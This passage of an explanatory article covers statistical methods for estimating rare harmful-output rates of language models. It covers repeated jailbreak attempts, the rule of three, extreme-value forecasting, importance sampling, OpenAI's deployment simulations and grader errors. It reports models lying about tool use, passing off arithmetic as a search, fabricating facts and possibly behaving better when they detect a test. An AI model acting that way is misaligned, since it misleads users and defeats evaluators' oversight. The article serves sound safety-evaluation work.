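These figures assume that every try uses the same query. Feng and colleagues also consider drawing a new random query for each try. The chance of at least one harmful output is then 1 − (1 − average p)^N, which is 99.99% after 100 tries in the example, the same as if all queries were equally risky. A tester who sends 100 different queries once each will therefore almost certainly see a harmful output, while one who sends a single random query 100 times has about a one-in-four chance of seeing none.

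### The same formula for swallowed microbes

People differ in their resistance to infection, just as queries differ in risk. Microbiologists assume that one living organism is enough to start an infection, that the number a person swallows follows a Poisson distribution, and that each organism survives or dies independently (Haas, 2002, *Conditional Dose‐Response Relationships for Microorganisms*). The exponential model gives every organism the same survival probability, r. The beta-Poisson model lets the probability vary according to a Beta distribution.

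If the number of organisms is known, the Poisson assumption is unnecessary. Averaging 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ over the Beta distribution gives

chance of infection = 1 − B(α, β + n)/B(α, β)

which is the formula for repeated queries with n organisms in place of N tries. *Risk assessment for airborne disease transmission by poly-pathogen aerosols* (2020) takes this average for an exact number of pathogen copies, giving each person their own value of r. In the comparison with language models, a query corresponds to a person and a try to an organism.

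The match depends on r varying between people. *Harnessing the theoretical foundations of the exponential and beta-Poisson dose-response models* shows that the Beta distribution in this model cannot represent variation among individual pathogens. If r varied independently from one pathogen to the next, only its average would matter, as it does when a tester uses a new random query for each try.

Microbiologists often replace the exact beta-Poisson formula with a simpler one, 1 − (1 + D/β)^(−α), where D is again the average dose. Teunis and Havelaar (2000), in *The Beta Poisson Dose‐Response Model Is Not a Single‐Hit Model*, showed that this approximation is least accurate at low doses, where many assessors need it most. At very low doses it gives a risk of α/β per organism, while the exact value is α/(α + β). For α = 0.4 and β = 4, the approximation is 10% too high. The error can be much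 larger. The Australian government guidance *Dose-response relationships*, from NHMRC, lists α = 0.0044 and β = 0.002 for norovirus, for which the approximation would give an impossible probability of 2.2 per virus. The guidance uses the exact formula, which gives 0.69. People who test language models can avoid this problem because they know exactly how many times they sent each query.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

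Sending every query thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that predicts the result of many attempts from a smaller number of attempts. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Three automated methods worded the attempts and two graders judged the replies, which gave 12 combinations of model, method and grader.

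For each combination, SABER takes the number of harmful replies each request received in n = 100 tries and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. It then predicts the share of requests with at least one harmful reply after N tries:

predicted share at N = 1 − (1 − observed share at n) × (n/N)^α

The formula works because, under the Beta model, the share of queries with no harmful output shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. In the worked example, 26.4% of queries have produced no harmful output after 100 tries. Ten times as many tries should multiply that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, leaving 10.5%. The exact formula gives 10.6%.

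Feng and colleagues compared SABER's predictions with the actual results at 1,000 tries and found an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method is less accurate because it estimates p as zero for any request with no harmful replies in 100 tries, and so predicts that the request will never produce one. SABER uses the pattern across all the requests to estimate how many of these will eventually produce a harmful reply.

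SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the actual share was 88.6%. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, too high in two and exact in one. These errors are small, but a developer relying on the method would more often understate the risk than overstate it. In several combinations almost every request had produced a harmful reply by 1,000 tries, which left little room for error and lowered the average error.

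More data improved the predictions. Raising the number of tries per request from 50 to 200 reduced the average error at 1,000 tries from 2.3 to 1.3 points. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The method can also estimate how many tries it takes for 95% of requests to produce a harmful reply. Using 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues reported three such estimates:

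| Actual number of tries | SABER's estimate |
|---|---|
| 484 | 466 |
| 320 | 382 |
| 223 | 197 |

The main test extends the data from 100 tries to 1,000. It does not show that the same curve would hold at a million tries, where the result depends on queries whose probabilities are far too small to estimate from 100 replies.

### When the Beta assumption fails

Under a Beta distribution, every query eventually produces a harmful output if someone tries often enough. Some queries may never do so, for example because a filter blocks the request before the model sees it. Feng and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a share π of queries can never succeed and the rest follow a Beta distribution, then

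chance of at least one harmful output = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)]

With α = 0.4, β = 4 and π = 20%, the chance after 100 tries is 59% instead of 74%. After 10,000 tries it is 77% instead of 96%, and it can never rise above 80%. Microbiologists face the same problem with norovirus, which cannot infect everyone. FAO recommends analysing susceptible people separately, which requires an estimate of how many there are.

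A query that can never produce harmful output is hard to distinguish from one that rarely does. Most of the queries that Angell and colleagues sent to Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4 produced no harmful output in 10,000 tries, and some may have a probability of zero. But a query with a probability of one in 100,000 would also produce none in 10,000 tries about 90% of the time. A statistical model that includes π and one that doesn't could therefore fit the same results but give very different predictions for a million tries.

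The probabilities may follow a different distribution. *Updated Parameters for Listeria monocytogenes Dose–Response Model Considering Pathogen Virulence* (Pouillot, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. This suits probabilities that vary over several powers of ten, as they may for queries to a well-defended model. For large N, the lower end of the distribution matters most, because the queries that have not yet produced a harmful output are mainly those with the smallest probabilities. Tests also provide the least data there. An assessor can fit more than one distribution and see how much their predictions differ.

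Even a good fit applies only to the requests, model and grader that produced it. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change if the mix of queries changes, as it would in ordinary traffic or among people who reword their requests after each refusal.

Grading errors add up as well. If a grader wrongly labels one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, and its errors are independent, a query that never gets a harmful output still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tries. Almost every query would then appear to fail eventually, even if many never do. If only one reply in 1,000 is labeled harmful, a tester should have someone check that reply before counting the query as a failure.

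## Measuring rates too small for ordinary tests

A few hundred test requests are too few to tell a harmful-reply rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. If a test produces no harmful replies, a simple formula shows how high the true rate could still be. Since 2025, researchers have published three methods for measuring rates below that limit.

### The rule of three

If a model's harmful-output rate is p and a tester draws n independent queries, the chance of seeing no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). To find the highest rate that fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so

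upper 95% limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They said to use it for samples of more than 30. The table applies it to language models.

| Replies with no harmful output | Highest rate still allowed, per 100,000 |
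|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 |
| 520 | 577 |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.1 |

The second row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. The last row uses the rate of the illustrative service that produces a thousand harmful outputs a day. A tester would need 3 million clean replies to show that a model is at least that safe.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a rate, not an estimate of it. A drug company that tests a medicine on 3,000 people and sees no liver failure can put the risk at no more than 1 in 1,000, but the true risk could be zero. Treating the limit as an estimate can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this happening with side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale, for which regulatory guidance calls for the rule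 of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a developer says that a new model fails half as often as the old one, and 520 prompts produce no harmful reply. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the halved rate as under the old one, which is strong evidence. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For an old rate p, the number of prompts that makes a clean result twice as likely under the halved rate is about

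n = 1.39/p

A rate of 1% requires 138 prompts, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 139,000. Kaur concludes that ordinary test collections are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare ones.

Both calculations assume that the queries are independent random draws from the traffic the tester cares about. If the queries come from a list of dangerous requests, the limit applies only to requests like those on the list. If the tester sends one request 520 times, the limit applies only to the probability of a harmful output each time that request is sent.

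Kaur's analysis also suggests a way around the limit by getting more information from each trial. Suppose an expert attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean replies in a test for a rate of 1 in 1,000. This helps classify a model as safe or unsafe, but it does not give a rate. The three newer methods do give a rate, and each gets its extra information from a different source.

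### Extending a line through the riskiest queries

A refusal looks the same whether the query had a one in a hundred or a one in a billion chance of producing something harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure this chance for each query, which they call the elicitation probability, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They then examine how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. The riskiest of 1,000 queries will usually be riskier than the riskiest of 100, and if the growth follows a regular pattern, a developer can extrapolate it to more queries than can be tested.

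The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory describes the largest values in a sample, and under fairly general conditions these follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each probability p to a score:

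ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. A query with a one-in-a-million probability has a score of −2.6, and one with an even chance has a score of 0.37. For a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries have higher scores. The forecast takes four steps:

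1. Estimate p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line to them by least squares, which gives a and b.
3. Put 1/n on the left for a service that will receive n queries, and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The result is a forecast of p, the probability that the riskiest of n queries produces a harmful output. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. If p is one in 10⁶ for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in n.

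| Number of queries | Probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The forecast in this invented example is also sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. Using ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive, but Jones and colleagues say their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

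The researchers tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. Sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing a dangerous fact. This takes a single calculation because a language model assigns a probability to every token, but it misses every other wording of the same fact.

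When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by several powers of ten on average. These misses involved very small probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was always below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten.

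For a release decision, forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high. The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The line tends to forecast too high, but a developer who used it without adjustment would still underestimate the worst query about one time in three. An assessor could allow for this with a safety factor.

Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries from 2.15 powers of ten to 1.29. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. This experiment comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, although a key term can appear in a useless reply.

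The worst query's risk differs from the harmful-output rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, produces the fixed sentence. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates a weakness of the method, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. No experiment has shown that the method's straight-line trend continues to a billion queries. The largest forecasts covered 500,000, and the researchers drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. In real use, the later queries would differ from the test queries if people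 changed their wording after a refusal or used a new model for new purposes.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because estimating a small probability from full replies takes many samples. Sampling 10,000 replies per request raised the share of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply from 1.6% to 74%. This took more than 3 million replies in total, yet 10,000 per request is still too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

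Angell and colleagues, who ran that test, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies much more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, that reply counts as only 1/5,000 of a reply. For k sampled replies, the estimate of the per-query probability is

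estimate = (1/k) × sum of [P(reply) / Q(reply)] × h(reply)

Here P is the probability of the reply under the original model, Q is its probability under the altered model, and h is 1 if the grader labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. A program can calculate P and Q exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens under each model.

Suppose the original model's true probability of giving a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000. Half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely as under the original. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful. Weighting each harmful reply by 1/5,000 gives an estimate of 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies, and could then conclude only that the probability was below about 0.6%.

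The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but it can still be unreliable. If the altered model almost never gives the original's most likely harmful reply, most runs will miss that reply and produce an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will include it with an enormous weight and produce one that is far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the original and use a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

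In a check against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, two faults that can appear in replies to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the fault was rarest.

Ordinary sampling can check an importance sampling estimate only if harmful replies are common enough to count. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, and the comparison soon becomes useless for smaller probabilities. The researchers excluded from this check any request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary samples. For some requests, the importance sampling formula gave estimates far below what 10,000 samples can detect, including one of 5 in a trillion,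 and no one has confirmed these by counting.

Using estimates that need less computation, the researchers could study how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each in ordinary language, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but changes of several powers of ten were common. An assessor can therefore learn little from a precise estimate for one wording about how the model will respond when someone else asks the same question.

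An assessor can deal with this by estimating many wordings and treating them as a sample. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability is at most τ, the chance that the riskiest of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, so this was easier than predicting requests on new subjects.

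The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The researchers also chose questions likely to cause trouble, because the probability of a bad reply to a typical harmless question is too small to check by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling efficiently measures the risk of a given query, but an assessor also needs to know what people ask in order to calculate a harmful-output rate.

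### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses records of conversations with its earlier models to forecast a new model's behavior before release. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model replace the old model's reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before. Graders with fixed instructions then count the known kinds, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

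Unlike a list of dangerous requests, this sample provides a direct estimate of the harmful-output rate because people sent these queries to OpenAI's models. The researchers left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let the company use their data to improve models.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as lying about the result of a search. The table gives eight of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 and the corresponding rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, all per 100,000 replies.

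| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

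OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was exact to the first decimal place.

A developer may mainly want to know whether a new model is better or worse than the last, rather than the exact rate. The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. With smaller changes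 included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The existing test made six errors in the 13 cases, three of them on extremism. It found no extremist output from any of the models, so it could not show a change in either direction, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. A count of zero hides differences between rates that are all too small for the test to detect, which is the problem behind the rule of three. The simulation's success on extremism also rests on small numbers, since a rate of 2 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations is about four replies.

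### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the prediction was not confirmed. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and assuming no change gave a good forecast in those cases.

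The simulation was more useful where rates changed more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them, so a developer cannot rely on the simulation only in those categories.

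The simulation outperformed Challenging Prompts, scoring better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and revised ones in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. Correcting these made both comparisons less favorable to the simulation. Such openness is unusual in tests of AI systems, and it lets outsiders see how much the conclusion depends on details of the analysis.

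The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic within the simulation. Any difference from its real replies then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what people ask. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking depends on a working browser, and the software that produced the simulated replies differed from the software that serves customers. OpenAI says it has since fixed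 that difference.

Tools pose a more general difficulty because an agent cannot safely repeat actions such as editing files or sending messages on live systems during a test. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model then had to distinguish the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses.

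Even a perfect simulation could not find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million. New kinds of misbehavior must be more common to be detected, because an audit may overlook a single example of something nobody has described. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit would notice a new kind that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than 2.9 per 100,000, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample on average. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000, but it applies only if the tester recognizes every failure.

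The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. It would have revealed calculator hacking if applied to a simulation of the earlier GPT-5.1, the model in which that fault first appeared. This is weak evidence that the audit would find other faults, because it is only one success and calculator hacking was fairly common.

### Whether models recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a lower rate of harmful outputs in the test than in real use, and adding more test questions will not correct this. Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell the difference by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use.

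| Source of the record | Share classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Six groups of ordinary tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The ordinary tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that give a model the chance to deceive. They were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

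A model may recognize a test when asked but not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, 26.8% of the tests for scheming and none of the mathematics or programming tests, though the model could identify nearly all of those last two kinds as tests. For harmful content and dishonesty, then, replayed conversations avoid a bias that might affect artificial scenarios. The measurement does not show how much the bias would change a rate, and it would miss a model that noticed a test without writing that it had.

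### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a developer has recent records of its own traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could use the same method by replacing OpenAI's records with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered these in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

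Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the parallel analysis by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. Estimates from WildChat also predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models is safer.

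The errors were concentrated in six categories linked to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, where they were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to models. Auditors also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in those categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, a small increase compared with the effect of outdated conversations.

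### When a grader's mistakes outnumber the failures

All three methods depend on a grader, and at low rates even a very good grader can produce a badly wrong figure. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula that the social network Pinterest uses when it estimates how often users see forbidden material:

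measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the share of harmful items the grader catches, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly labels harmful. When harm is rare, almost every item is harmless, so the second term can easily exceed the first.

If 10 million replies have a true harmful-output rate of 1 in 100,000, 100 of them are harmful, and a grader that catches 90% of those finds 90. The table adds the grader's false positives.

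| False-positive rate | False positives | Measured rate per 100,000 | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100.9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.9 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 90% |

If 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, a grader that is right about 99.9% of harmless replies gives a rate about 100 times too high. It would also hide real progress, because if the developer halved the true rate, the measured rate would only fall from 100.9 to about 100.5 per 100,000.

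If the tester knows r and f, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models used as graders. The tester estimates r and f from a set of replies that people have also labeled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. At low rates, the correction is unstable even with a good grader, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. In the first row of the table, underestimating f by 1% would double the corrected rate, and overestimating it by 1% would bring the rate close to zero. Measuring f that precisely would take about 10 million harmless replies with human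 labels.

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before Casey had tested positive. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it gave one in 13,000, the probability that Casey had the disorder was 4.9%. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could have been as high as 3 in 13,000, which would have lowered the probability to 1.7%. Casey turned out to be healthy.

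The rule of three also applies to graders. A grader that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless replies could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would add 300 false alarms per 100,000 replies. A check of 1,000 replies is far too small for a grader meant to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI's figures are open to this kind of error, but the formula limits its size because the measured rate can't be lower than the contribution from false positives. When the extremism grader flags 0.9 replies per 100,000, its false-positive rate on that traffic must be about 0.9 per 100,000 or less. That is a very low error rate, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged replies were actually extremist. The forecasts and the later measurements also used the same graders, so any consistent mistake appears in both. A close match shows that the simulation predicts what the graders will flag after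 release, which may differ from what a person would find.

As with repeated queries, the most direct remedy is to have people check the replies that the grader flags. In the first row of the table, they would read about 10,000 replies instead of 10 million and find the 90 harmful ones. Pinterest reduces the work further with a version of importance sampling. Its system is more likely to pick items that many people saw or that another model rates as risky, then weights each item to cancel out the extra chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that the company has run this daily for more than a year. They also found that most false positives are borderline, so part of a grader's error may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

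Checking flagged replies doesn't find the harmful replies that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied graders for agents that carry out transactions and found that they recognized only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. On one set of conversations, the grader flagged nothing although failures were present. If a grader is known to catch a share r of harmful replies, a clean result from n replies gives an upper limit of 3/(r × n) on the harmful rate, instead of 3/n. For a grader that catches one in five, the limit is 15/n, so the 300,000 clean replies that seemed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 would only show a rate below 1 in 20,000. If nobody has measured r, a clean result doesn't set an upper limit on the rate.

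## The benchmark dose and its equivalent for a model

For decades, toxicologists set a limit for human exposure to a chemical by dividing its no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, by safety factors. The NOAEL is the highest dose in a study at which investigators found no statistically significant harm. But investigators can miss harm, just as a tester can see no harmful outputs from a model that sometimes produces them. Many regulators now prefer the benchmark dose, which is the dose that causes a specified amount of harm.

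### Why smaller studies permit larger doses

If none of 10 animals given a dose falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 10 would stay healthy. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the highest plausible rate is 6%.

A small study can miss harm even when some animals fall ill. Suppose 3 of 10 dosed animals fall ill and none of 10 undosed animals do. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the dose could count as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). If the same share of dosed animals fell ill in a larger study, 15 of 50 against none of 50 undosed animals, the difference would be highly significant and the NOAEL would have to be lower. Crump (1984), who proposed the benchmark dose, objected that smaller experiments tend to give higher no-effect levels, even though larger experiments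 can provide better evidence of safety.

The undetected harm can be large. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes a study of a stomach condition with 10 animals at each dose. The study's NOAEL was 450 mg/kg, but as many as 47% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy could have been affected at that dose. For other substances that EFSA or an international pesticide panel had assessed, this figure ranged from about 3% to 30%.

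Developers who want a clean result have a reason to run shorter safety tests. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 messages, a test of 100 messages has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful replies, while a test of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a report by the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), describes the same incentive in toxicology, where using the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) discourages larger and better studies.

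A developer could calculate a NOAEL for a chatbot by testing conversations of 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns. It might then approve the longest length at which harmful replies were not significantly more common than at 5 turns. Running fewer conversations at each length would tend to raise the approved length.

### How to calculate a benchmark dose

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response.
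2. Fit a curve R(d) that gives the share of animals affected at each dose d.
3. Convert the curve to extra risk, which allows for animals that would have fallen ill anyway.
4. Find the dose at which the extra risk equals the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose, or BMD.
5. Calculate the lower limit of the benchmark dose, or BMDL, usually so that there is 95% confidence that the true benchmark dose is higher.

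The formula for extra risk is

extra risk = [R(d) − R(0)] / [1 − R(0)]

Here R(0) is the share affected at zero dose. If 20% of undosed animals and 28% of those given a particular dose fall ill, the extra risk is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The dose harms one in ten of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy.

For yes-or-no effects such as tumours, EFSA and the EPA both use a benchmark response of 10%. This is roughly the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect, so assessors can usually estimate the dose without extending the curve far beyond the data. It is also close to the harm that could go undetected at a typical NOAEL. Regulators do not consider it acceptable to harm one animal in ten, so they later apply safety factors to get from this dose to an acceptable one.

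For effects measured on a scale, such as body weight, EFSA's default in 2017 was a 5% change in the average. The revised *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) instead asks assessors to choose a change that matters biologically for each effect. If experts cannot justify any particular size of change, they should not use that effect to set a limit. The EPA defines the response in standard deviations, so the same percentage change counts for less when animals vary more.

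The benchmark dose uses the whole curve, whereas a NOAEL compares each dose only with the undosed group. Hardy and colleagues give an example using the body weights of animals at six doses. The NOAEL was 76 mg/kg, and comparing that group with the undosed animals could rule out only losses above 4.7%. A curve fitted to all six groups could rule out losses above 1.3% at the same dose. The BMDL for a 5% loss was 170 mg/kg, more than twice the NOAEL. The benchmark method can therefore give a higher starting dose than the NOAEL, but it specifies how much harm that dose might cause.

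### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Researchers give a chemical to two groups of 40 animals and leave a third group undosed.

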